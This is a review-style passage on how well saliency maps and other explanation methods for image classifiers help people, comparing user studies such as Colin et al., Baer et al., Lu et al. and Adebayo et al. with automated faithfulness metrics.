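In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) compared six explanation methods. They recruited 1,150 people online, of whom 723 passed all the attention and comprehension checks. Each person did one task under one condition, which left about 30 people per combination after the checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images labelled by the network, then predicted the network's labels for seven new images. They could look back at the five examples, but the new images had no maps.

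The tasks represent three reasons for wanting an explanation:

- **Husky vs. Wolf.** The researchers trained a network on a biased set of photographs, so that it relied on the background (snow or grass) instead of the animal. The maps should help people spot the bias.
- **Leaves.** A network sorts leaves into two plant families whose shapes don't distinguish them. It seems to use the veins or the edge of the leaf, and the maps should help people discover this.
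- **Foxes.** ResNet50, trained on ImageNet, often confuses red foxes with kit foxes. The maps should help people work out when it fails.

For the huskies and the foxes, the network was wrong about half of the images. The researchers didn't control for prior knowledge for the leaves because they didn't expect crowd workers to know botany.

One of the six methods was Grad-CAM. Another, Saliency, uses the gradient of the class score to mark the pixels where a tiny change would most affect that score. SmoothGrad averages these gradients over noisy copies of the image, which makes the map less speckled. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and Gradient × Input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Occlusion covers the image one patch at a time and records how far the score falls.

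One comparison group saw no maps, and the other saw maps that marked visually striking areas of the picture without using the network. If any coloured overlay helped people by making them look harder, the second group would improve too.

Colin and colleagues call their measure Utility. Let $f(x)$ be the network's label for image $x$, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ the prediction of a person who has studied $K$ examples with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ the prediction of a person who has studied the same examples without them. Then

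$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x)=f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x)=f(x)\big)}$$

A Utility score above 1 means the explanations helped. After the first round of Husky vs. Wolf, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 77.6% of the network's labels, and people without maps 55.7%, so Utility was 77.6/55.7 ≈ 1.39. In the later rounds it was 1.29 and 1.34. Grad-CAM's overall score, which summarises the whole curve, was 1.34.

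| | Husky vs. Wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly on Husky vs. Wolf. Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly on leaves. No method helped on the foxes, where people without maps averaged about 60%.

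The gains on leaves look smaller than they were, because Utility is a ratio. People without maps already predicted about 75% of the leaf labels, so even perfect predictions would have given a Utility of only about 1.33. The best method raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on Husky vs. Wolf and 10 on leaves.

Colin and colleagues conclude from the last row that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence for this is weak, since the effects are small and the one on leaves is in the opposite direction. The row does show that a coloured overlay alone doesn't produce gains like Grad-CAM's.

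Saliency tied for the worst method on Husky vs. Wolf and for the best on leaves. Colin and colleagues think this depends on the size of the features the network uses. When a network relies on a large area of snow, a Saliency map breaks it into many small patches, and a viewer can't tell whether the network responded to the snow or to some complicated arrangement of details. Leaf veins are fine details, so a finely marked map suits them, while Grad-CAM's coarse grid blurs them. If this is right, a speckled map helps people when the network relies on small features that they can see once they know where to look.

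### Did the more faithful methods help more?

Colin and colleagues compared usefulness with faithfulness by computing deletion scores for every method on every task, then repeated the comparison with insertion and a version of faithfulness correlation. None of the three metrics predicted Utility well. Low faithfulness couldn't explain why the methods failed on the fox task, and on the other two tasks, some of the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. The researchers describe the relationship as weak and possibly inverse, and suggest that focusing too heavily on faithfulness may make explanations less useful.

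Six methods are too few to support that suggestion. To test a correlation $r$ across $n$ methods, statisticians convert it to

$$t=\frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

With $n=6$, $t$ must be larger than 2.776 in size to be significant at the 5% level. Solving for $r$ gives

$$|r|>\frac{2.776}{\sqrt{4+2.776^2}}\approx 0.81$$

If the true correlation between faithfulness and usefulness were 0.5, which would matter a good deal in practice, a study with six methods would reach statistical significance only about one time in six. Measurement error lowers that chance further, because each Utility score comes from about 30 people. Pooling the tasks gives 18 points, but they come from the same six methods applied to three networks, and the differences between methods on the foxes may be due to chance.

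So these results can't establish that faithfulness is unrelated to usefulness, let alone that it does harm. They do give some evidence against a strong positive link, because some of the methods that did best on deletion were among the least useful on both tasks where maps helped.

Colin and colleagues considered whether some maps were faithful but too complicated. They measured complexity by how well a map compresses as a JPEG file. A smooth blob compresses much better than scattered specks, so this measure depends on how the marked pixels are arranged, unlike the entropy measure that Bhatt and colleagues proposed. On Husky vs. Wolf, simpler maps correlated strongly with better performance. On leaves the result was inconclusive. The fox maps were not noticeably more complex than the others, so complexity doesn't explain why they failed.

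Their preferred explanation, an objection Elisha and colleagues also raise, is that attribution maps show "where" but not "what". A map that highlights a fox's ears doesn't show whether the network responded to their being pointed or round. This shouldn't matter much when the maps highlight snow in one class and grass in the other, because anyone can see the difference. But for two kinds of fox, the highlighted areas may look nearly the same.

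To test this, they cut out the regions each method marked as most important and used an automated metric to measure how similar those regions looked across the two classes. Similarity was higher for the foxes (0.38 to 0.41) than for the huskies and wolves (0.24 to 0.31). The leaves fell in between but varied more (0.28 to 0.44). Across all tasks and methods, higher similarity was associated with lower Utility.

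Within each task, the published scores give a correlation between similarity and Utility of about −0.97 on Husky vs. Wolf, −0.62 on leaves and −0.31 on the foxes, so only the first passes the 0.81 threshold. Much of the overall pattern comes from differences between the tasks, and three tasks can differ in many ways besides similarity. The similarity score may also partly measure accuracy, because maps that correctly mark snow for one class and grass for the other will score low on similarity, while maps that miss the background will not.

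If maps fail on the foxes because they don't show what the network responds to, concept-based explanations should do better there. *CRAFT* (2022), which introduced the concept-based method of that name, ran the same three tasks. CRAFT beat all six attribution methods and ACE on Husky vs. Wolf and on leaves, which is good evidence that showing people what a network responds to can help them predict it. But neither CRAFT nor ACE beat the no-explanation group on the foxes, the task this hypothesis was meant to explain. Perhaps CRAFT's concepts were too broad to capture the difference between two foxes. Or the network's mistakes may follow no rule that a person could learn from 15 examples, in which case no explanation would have helped.

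### Changing only the correctness

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that explanation methods also differ in how their maps look. If people predict better with Grad-CAM than with Saliency, the reason could be its accuracy, its smoothness or how little of the picture it marks. Comparing more methods would not by itself fix this problem. The researchers also object to image tasks in general, because people can use what they already know about animals to make up for a poor explanation.

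The experiment used artificial time series, each drawn as a wandering line of 200 points with a 30-point feature inserted at a random position. The supposed AI answered "Class A" if the feature was a peak and "Class B" if it was a valley. The rest of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size, which made the inserted one hard to find by eye. A coloured band, made to look like an attribution map, marked the feature's position.

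The researchers varied how much of the band covered the feature: 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. They reduced the overlap by sliding the band sideways, which left its appearance unchanged. The band's position gave no clue to the class, so the band could stay visible during the test and people still had to look at the line underneath it.

Each of the 200 participants saw bands of only one quality. They made 20 practice predictions, seeing the AI's answer after each, and then 20 test predictions without feedback. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. At the end, they described in their own words the pattern they thought the AI used.

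| Correctness of the explanations | Mean accuracy | People who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.690 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 0.625 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.544 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.525 | 2 of 48 |

People given fully correct explanations did significantly better than those given explanations that were 70% or 55% correct, by about 15 and 17 points respectively. Performance could fall little further below 70% because people were already close to guessing. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Performance dropped by 6.6 points, but the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 15.

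Of the 51 people given fully correct explanations, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test predictions right, while many of the others stayed near chance. When the explanations were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Worse explanations seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate.

Some people also predicted the AI well without correctly describing its rule. Of the 23 people who did well with fully correct explanations, 12 mentioned peaks and valleys, nine described some other pattern and two said they had found none. The other 11 may have learned to associate shapes with answers without being able to say how, since an abstract pattern is hard to put into words. A good forward simulation score therefore doesn't guarantee that an explanation will let an auditor state what a model relies on.

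People's ratings of their own understanding were again a poor guide to their accuracy. In the 55% group, who were barely better than chance, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the 100% group. Ratings were somewhat related to accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, so people who were getting bad explanations could not tell this from their own sense of understanding.

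The experiment is much better evidence that correctness can affect people's predictions than a correlation across six methods. But it doesn't contradict Colin and colleagues. The differences between real attribution methods may be closer to the step from 100% to 85% than to the one from 100% to 55%, and nobody knows where current methods would fall on this scale. The tasks also differed. Colin and colleagues' participants had to learn a rule and apply it to pictures shown without maps, while Baer and colleagues' participants could see the band for every prediction.

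The result also doesn't validate the usual faithfulness metrics. Correctness here meant overlap with a region the researchers had chosen, and there was no trained model on which to test the effect of removing parts of the input. Baer and colleagues leave open whether deletion and similar metrics measure the same property. A real network might use several parts of an input at once, and a real explanation method would make messier errors than a band slightly out of place.

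The study also had no group without explanations, so the near-chance results at 70% and 55% have two possible causes. The displaced bands may have contained too little information, or they may have drawn some people away from a feature they would otherwise have found.

The bands were always compact and easy to see, so the experiment did not test scattered explanations like the dog specks. Even so, when asked what the AI used, 23 of the 200 participants described only the coloured areas, for example as the "hot" parts, and never mentioned the line underneath. Six of the 23 had received fully correct explanations.

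## Do people recognise and prefer the explanations that metrics rank highest?

Besides forward simulation, researchers have asked people to name an object from part of a picture, to decide whether an AI's label is right, and to rate how much they like or trust an explanation. The results agree most closely with automated metrics when people do nearly the same task as the network.

### Naming an object from part of a picture

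Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, based their test on a guessing game. About 3,200 crowd workers saw pictures of food or animals with only the top 5% of pixels showing, as ranked by an attribution method, and chose a label from a list. If they chose wrongly or didn't know, they saw more pixels. The researchers plotted people's accuracy against the share of pixels showing and measured the area under the curve. They then put a network in the workers' place, once keeping the top pixels, as insertion does, and once removing them, as deletion does. For the food pictures, the areas were:

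| | People, top pixels kept (higher is better) | Network, top pixels kept (higher is better) | Network, top pixels removed (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.639 | 0.669 | 0.159 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.469 | 0.340 | 0.060 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.425 | 0.265 | 0.072 |
| Plain gradient | 0.396 | 0.316 | 0.087 |
| Random pixels | 0.334 | 0.136 | 0.140 |

Grad-CAM ranked first in the human evaluation and in the test that gave the network only the top-ranked pixels, but it ranked last in the removal test, below randomly chosen pixels.

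Lu and colleagues stress that no automated test reproduced people's ranking exactly, but most came close. In their published ranks, the correlation between people and the keep test is 0.9 for both food and animals, where 1 means the same order. For the removal test, it is 0 for food and 0.3 for animals. For ROAR and a related retraining test, it is between 0.7 and 0.9. These correlations are imprecise because they cover only five methods, and one of those, random pixels, is easy to beat. Without random pixels, the correlation is still 0.8 for the keep test but negative for the removal test.

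It makes sense that the results agree closely with the keep test, because naming an object this way is insertion with a person in place of the network. Lu and colleagues think people did well with Grad-CAM because it reveals connected regions. They compare removing many scattered pixels to adding noise, which can mislead a network.

Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, found no such agreement between people's results and a network's. They showed 62 people ten photographs of happy or angry faces, with between 5% and 60% of the pixels visible. People recognised the emotion best with Guided Backpropagation and worst with the plain gradient. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network to the pixels, fell in between. The gaps were widest at around 15% of the pixels. When a network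 classified the same kind of masked faces, the methods had no stable ranking, and the plain gradient sometimes did best.

This shows that the metric failed to separate the three methods, which is weaker than showing that it ranked them differently from people. With ten photographs, the network gives only ten answers per method and mask size, while 62 people give 620, so a difference was harder to detect with the metric. The study also left out Grad-CAM, which stood out most in the larger experiment.

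A naming test measures whether people can tell what a mask contains, so it can't show that the network used those pixels. A program that ignored the network and always revealed an animal's face first would probably score very well on it.

### The same fragments for people and a network

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues compared image areas chosen by attribution methods with those chosen by people. They used 60 photographs of objects, indoor scenes and landscapes, and blacked out all but 5% of each.

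Four procedures selected the visible 5%. One used eye tracking to find where 25 people had looked while classifying the whole photograph, and another used outlines that the same people had drawn around the most relevant area. The other two were Grad-CAM and XRAI, a method that adds up Integrated Gradients scores over whole regions of the picture. Both were applied to a ResNet-152 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene.

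In the stricter of two experiments, 24 people saw a label such as "lighthouse" for a second, then a fragment, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. Wrong labels always came from the same type of picture as the fragment, so a windmill fragment might follow "lighthouse" but never "desert". The researchers also gave the fragments to the ResNet-152 and counted how often the right label was among its top five predictions.

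| Area chosen by | Objects: people's errors | Objects: network correct | Indoor: people's errors | Indoor: network correct | Landscapes: people's errors | Landscapes: network correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 4.0% | 35% | 6.2% | 0% | 12.9% | 5% |
| Drawing | 4.2% | 80% | 9.0% | 0% | 10.4% | 15% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 30% | 6.0% | 0% | 15.0% | 15% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 50% | 16.2% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

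Of the two attribution methods, XRAI worked better on objects and Grad-CAM worked better on landscapes, both for people and for the network. Grad-CAM often marked the base of a lighthouse or windmill and left out the more distinctive top. XRAI tended to mark single things with clear edges, such as a tree in a wheat field. This agreement between people and the network is evidence against a universal gap between what a network can use and what people can recognise.

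This evidence is limited, though. There were only 20 photographs of each type, so the network's preference amounts to ten objects against six, and three landscapes against none. People's preference on landscapes was significant in the first experiment but not in the second. The network recognised no indoor scenes from the fragments. When the researchers enlarged the fragments, it did best on indoor scenes with XRAI, the method people had found hardest at 5%. The researchers did not test people on the larger fragments.

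People made almost the same number of errors with areas chosen by human gaze as with areas people had drawn. The network recognised 80% of the objects from the drawn areas but only 35% from the gaze areas, even though the two kinds of area overlapped considerably. Müller and colleagues suspect that the network did worse with the gaze areas because they were broken into separate blobs with sharp edges, which people could ignore. With the dog specks, people were the ones who couldn't cope with fragments.

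The network also recognised more objects from the drawings than from either explanation of its own decisions, even though the people who made the drawings were not trying to explain the network. A metric that only checks whether a network recognises what is left of an image would therefore rank the drawings above real explanations.

### Deciding whether the AI is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether attribution maps help people catch a classifier's mistakes. The 320 lay participants saw photographs with a ResNet-34's label and confidence score, and decided whether each label was correct. One group saw nothing else. A second also saw a Grad-CAM map, and a third saw a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a region of limited size that keeps the class score as high as possible. A fourth saw a map of the most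 eye-catching object, made without the classifier, and a fifth saw the three most similar training photographs with the same label.

The network had misclassified two thirds of the photographs, half of them because of tiny deliberate changes.

| | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
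| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people's performance did not differ significantly between the three kinds of map, even though one had nothing to do with the classifier. The similar photographs helped significantly more than Grad-CAM did. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation or similar photographs than with the confidence score alone. The researchers observe that maps often mark a broad part of a dog's body without picking out the feature that distinguishes the breed.

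The results for maps look better on unaltered ImageNet photographs when weighted by how often each kind of photograph occurs. An automatic rule that accepted labels above a confidence threshold was right 80.8% of the time. People shown confidence scores were right 84.8% of the time, and people shown maps were right up to 88.8% of the time.

Such team scores can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to understanding. Most people who saw explanations accepted the AI's label more often, which raises accuracy when the AI is usually right and lowers it when the AI is usually wrong. Prior knowledge also affects the scores, since someone who can recognise a lorikeet can reject the label "bee eater" without a map.

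*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of attribution maps and found similarly mixed results. Forty-seven of the studies included a comparison without explanations. On at least one measure, 55% of these reported a benefit, 30% a disadvantage and 70% no effect. In tasks about the image itself, maps usually helped only when the AI was right.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether automated scores predicted people's accuracy. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in all other cases.

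All three scores measure how well a map matches a box drawn around the object, so they are not faithfulness metrics, although others often cite these figures as evidence against automated metrics in general. The analysis also used only photographs that the network had labelled correctly, so the correct answer was always to accept the label. It therefore tested whether better-placed maps made people agree with the AI more often. Some photographs had as few as two viewers per map, which made the accuracy figures coarse and would weaken any real correlation.

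### Ratings, understanding and metrics in one experiment

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings, understanding and mathematical metrics for the same maps. The 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology, each saw maps from only one method (Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation).

For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three photographs with their maps. They estimated how often a ResNet50 would recognise that class, then predicted which of six further photographs it would classify correctly, a task close to forward simulation. At the end, they rated their satisfaction with the explanations and their trust in the maps and the classifier.

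| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error when estimating accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions for new photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
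| Best score, out of seven metrics | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Ratings did not differ significantly between the methods. Understanding was best with Grad-CAM, whose users estimated accuracy significantly better than the other two groups and made significantly fewer wrong predictions than the LIME group. Guided Backpropagation had the best score on four of the seven metrics.

Grad-CAM's advantage was small, and people guessing at random would have been wrong about half the time. Part of the advantage may come from how the maps were presented. The Grad-CAM maps lay over a clearly visible photograph, while the photograph was faint behind the LIME maps and absent from the Guided Backpropagation maps. All groups saw the original photographs separately, but Kares and colleagues acknowledge that an overlay may reduce mental effort.

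Counting wins also hides a disagreement between the metrics. Grad-CAM was best on insertion and Guided Backpropagation on deletion, the same split that Lu and colleagues found. In both studies, people did best with the method that scored highest on insertion. But insertion failed to predict usefulness in the study by Colin and colleagues, so it isn't a reliable guide.

Kares and colleagues then tested, within each method, whether people estimated accuracy better for classes whose maps had better scores. For two methods, better deletion scores went with better estimates. With Guided Backpropagation, a deletion score worse by 0.1 went with estimates about 4.3 points further off. Insertion scores were unrelated to how accurate people's estimates were for two methods, and for LIME better scores went with worse estimates. For Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, estimates were better when more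 of a map's weight fell inside a box around the object.

These patterns come from only 12 classes. The statistical model allowed for differences between people but not for some classes being harder to judge than others, so it probably overstates how certain the results are.

Kares and colleagues used two measures of how concentrated a map is, entropy and sparseness, and treated a low value as good for both. The two measures ranked the three methods in exactly opposite orders, which suggests that a high sparseness value means a more concentrated map. If so, Guided Backpropagation scored best on five metrics instead of four. Two of the results that the researchers call counterintuitive would also be unsurprising, because people would have done better with more concentrated maps from Guided Backpropagation and LIME.

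### What ratings can show

Ratings can show whether people are likely to accept an explanation, which matters if they are free to ignore it. But the ratings in this experiment were identical despite differences in how well people judged the classifier. *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* (Mohseni, Block and Ragan, 2021) compared people's ratings of Grad-CAM and LIME with areas that other people had marked as important, and found that the ratings were biased by how an explanation looked and by the type of error the model had made.

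Ratings worked much better in Dresden, where 32 participants from the earlier experiments scored how well each fragment showed its category. Their preferences matched the error rates for both objects, where they gave XRAI 8.6 out of 10 and Grad-CAM 6.7, and indoor scenes, where they gave XRAI 4.5 and Grad-CAM 7.2.

The results may differ because the studies asked different questions, and people may have preferences that show up only when they can compare explanations. The Dresden participants compared all four kinds of fragment and knew the correct label, so they could judge how well each one showed a lighthouse. Kares and colleagues asked people for a general opinion of the only method they had seen. They also cite an experiment by Khadivpour and colleagues in which people ranked the methods directly and preferred Grad-CAM to LIME.

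### Ratings of counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the model's output, such as "if this mushroom had no odour, the model would have called it edible". *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, March 2026) compared seven automated metrics for such explanations with ratings from 167 people.

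The study covered 85 explanations of predictions about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, all made from tables of facts. Each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, which the researchers averaged into one quality score. The metrics included the number of facts changed, the size of the changes, and how closely the altered case resembled the training data.

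The trust score was the only metric that correlated significantly with the quality score across all 85 explanations. It measures how much closer the altered case lies to training examples of its new class than to those of any other class. Its correlation was 0.307, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations were all weaker than 0.1.

Even the direction of the one clear result is uncertain. People answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing it. If the scale wasn't reversed, explanations with higher trust scores got worse ratings.

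The overall figures also average together opposite patterns. Several metrics correlated negatively with ratings for mushrooms (between −0.38 and −0.64) and positively for obesity (between 0.37 and 0.52), while no correlation was significant for heart disease. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted few, small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity.

They also tried to predict the ratings from every possible combination of metrics. Every type of model they report did worse, on average, than guessing the mean rating. But each dataset had only 25 to 30 explanations, so such models easily overfit, and the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more within a dataset. The results make a strong general link between the metrics and the ratings unlikely, but they can't rule out a moderate one.

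The study provides little evidence about faithfulness, because every explanation it used correctly described a change that flipped the model's prediction. The explanations differed in how simple and realistic those changes were. Even metrics of these qualities predicted ratings poorly, though the qualities seem closer to what people care about.

### The studies side by side

Only 14 of the 68 studies in the 2024 review compared human performance with automated metrics. Müller writes that the two typically diverge, citing Lu and colleagues and the Dresden experiments among others, although both of these also show substantial agreement between human performance and the metrics.

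| Study | Human measure | Automated metric | Relation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Naming food and animals from the top pixels | Network's accuracy with the top pixels kept or removed | Rank correlation of 0.9 when kept, 0 to 0.3 when removed |
| Biessmann and Refiano | Naming emotions in masked faces | Network's performance on masked faces | Clear ranking from people, no stable ranking from the metric |
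| Müller and colleagues | Matching 5% fragments to labels | Network's recognition of the same fragments | Agreement on attribution methods for objects and landscapes, disagreement on gaze and drawings |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Deciding whether the AI's label is right | Match between the map and a box around the object | Correlations from −0.12 to 0.22 |
| Kares and colleagues | Satisfaction and trust | Seven metrics, including insertion and deletion | No difference in ratings, though the metrics differed |
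| Kares and colleagues | Estimating the classifier's accuracy | The same seven metrics | Grad-CAM best with people, Guided Backpropagation best on four metrics |
| Liedeker and colleagues | Ratings of counterfactual explanations | Seven metrics of simplicity, realism and similar qualities | One correlation of 0.31, the rest weaker than 0.1 |

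## Why not simply choose the explanations that people find clear?

If a faithful explanation can be unreadable, one apparent remedy is to show people several explanations and keep the ones they approve of. The argument against doing so has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People judge an explanation by how they would do the task themselves.
2. The model may do the task differently.
3. So people may approve of a false account of the model and reject a true one.

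Suppose a network recognises dogs by the animal in 80 out of 100 photographs and by the lawn in the other 20, and viewers approve of any map that marks the dog. A perfectly accurate method would win approval 80 times, while a program that ignored the network and outlined the dog would win it all 100 times. The program's advantage comes entirely from the 20 photographs where the network relies on the lawn, which a person would want to know about.

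The second premise is well supported, for instance by the network that relied on jerseys to recognise basketball. The first describes only a tendency, since the researchers whose Grad-CAM maps highlighted the faces of doctors and nurses blamed the training data rather than the maps.

Jacovi and Goldberg warned against judging faithfulness by human opinion, including by answers that people prepare in advance, such as the words they think a model should use. These answers describe only what people think the model should do, but an explanation has to work for the model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. Expertise may not be enough protection. In a study by Kaur and colleagues, which Jacovi and Goldberg cite, even experts trusted explanations too readily.

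### Maps of a destroyed network

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps that look sensible depend on the network at all. They used two checks:

- **Randomising the weights.** They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting at the output and working down layer by layer, and redrew the map at each stage.
- **Randomising the labels.** They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

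A map that describes what a network has learned should change in both cases, but some maps hardly did. One network estimated children's ages from bone X-rays. Guided Backpropagation produced virtually the same map for this network as for one with completely random weights.

People had found the combination of Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM easier to read than Guided Backpropagation alone, but it also failed. Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input kept much of the image's structure too. The plain gradient passed, although its maps are less attractive.

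Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. They warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes. A viewer who expects a network to recognise a dog by its shape will see the dog's outline in the map and take it as evidence that the network does so.

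They showed how the outlines arise in a very small network, which slides a 3 by 3 filter with weights $w$ over a picture, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$, away from the border, is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

where $\ell$ is the network's output and $a$ is 1 wherever the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area, all nine values of $a$ are the same, so neighbouring pixels get the same gradient. At an edge, some are 1 and others 0, so the gradient changes. This happens with random weights as well as trained ones. Adebayo and colleagues thought something similar might happen in deeper networks, but did not prove it.

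Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) point out in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* that Integrated Gradients multiplies its result by the difference between the image and the baseline. That difference doesn't depend on the model, but it makes the picture visible in the map. The maps still showed the picture from the third randomised layer onwards, but looked random when the multiplication was left out.

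However, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell close to zero for both versions as soon as the last layer was randomized. Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels, which had changed almost completely, although a viewer could still see the same object. The problem seems to be specific to images. In a film review classifier, maps over words changed whether or not Kokhlikyan and colleagues included the multiplication.

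### Was the test fair?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, dispute what these checks show about particular methods because most of the test pictures had a single object in the centre. A random network may also respond mainly to that object, so an accurate method could produce similar maps for the trained and random networks.

Yona and Greenfeld placed two pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both marked only the espresso for the trained network, but marked both pictures for a random one. So Guided Backpropagation does respond to training, at least on this task. The evidence is mainly example maps, though Yona and Greenfeld knew which half of each combined picture a correct map should mark.

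Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further faults. The first is in how the test compares maps. A common measure, structural similarity (SSIM), contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a constant. If both maps are independent random noise, the covariance is about zero and the similarity is very low. The test treats low similarity as success, so a map of pure noise gets an excellent score. This helps gradient methods, whose maps are noisy.

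The second fault is that randomising a network from the top leaves its lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that skip layers. In one such network, ResNet-34, randomising a single layer left the scores for the 1,000 classes clearly correlated with the originals, so an accurate map shouldn't have changed much either.

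Binder and colleagues also covered image regions in order of importance and found that Guided Backpropagation was substantially more faithful than three gradient methods that do better on the randomisation test. This result fits Guided Backpropagation's good deletion scores in the user studies by Lu and Kares and their colleagues.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One of their versions randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes, instead of how similar it looks. This version ranked Guided Backpropagation above the gradient methods, reversing the original order. The maps from all ten methods changed to some degree, so every method depends at least partly on the weights, but all scored poorly in absolute terms. In some settings, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked slightly below a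 random map.

Researchers still use the original check, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applied it to a new method, SplitLRP, as one diagnostic among several. After the researchers randomised the last three feed-forward layers of a VGG16, the rank correlation between the old and new maps was still about 1.00. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) examines the routes by which a method traces the output back to the pixels. These routes differed between trained and randomised networks even when the finished maps looked alike.

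The usual view now is that sensitivity to the weights is necessary but not sufficient. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of evaluation methods, says that a map that changes with the weights may still be incorrect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that a method can pass both randomisation checks and still be uninformative for practical tasks.

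The original criticism of Guided Backpropagation was therefore probably too harsh, but human approval is still weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. The X-ray maps may have matched because the method was bad or because a random network also responds to bones. Either way, a doctor looking at one could not have told whether the network had learned anything. The randomisation test can't replace human judgement either, because the weakness that Binder and colleagues found means it gives high scores to maps that nobody could read.

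### Captions and confidence

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested whether people can tell from saliency maps what a network relies on. The paper also introduced TCAV, the concept score that ACE later adopted. They wrote a caption on each picture in a set of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks on versions of the set with different proportions of wrong captions. To find out what each network used, they tested it on pictures without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it was relying on the image rather than the caption.

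They then recruited 50 crowd workers and used two of the networks, one trained with captions that were always right and one trained with random words. Each worker did six tasks, all about the same network. In each task, the worker saw four pictures with maps from Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad, rated how important the image and the caption were to the network, and said how confident they were.

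The maps conveyed whether the image or the caption mattered more 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In more than half of the conditions, people either saw no significant difference or picked the wrong one. For cabs, both networks relied more on the image. But people thought the caption mattered more to the network trained on correct captions, and they saw no difference for the network trained on random words, even though it could not have learned anything about the label from those words.

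The workers rated themselves "very confident" about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Their confidence therefore did not indicate whether they had misunderstood the network. Similarly, people in the time-series experiment by Baer and colleagues could not tell that their explanations were bad.

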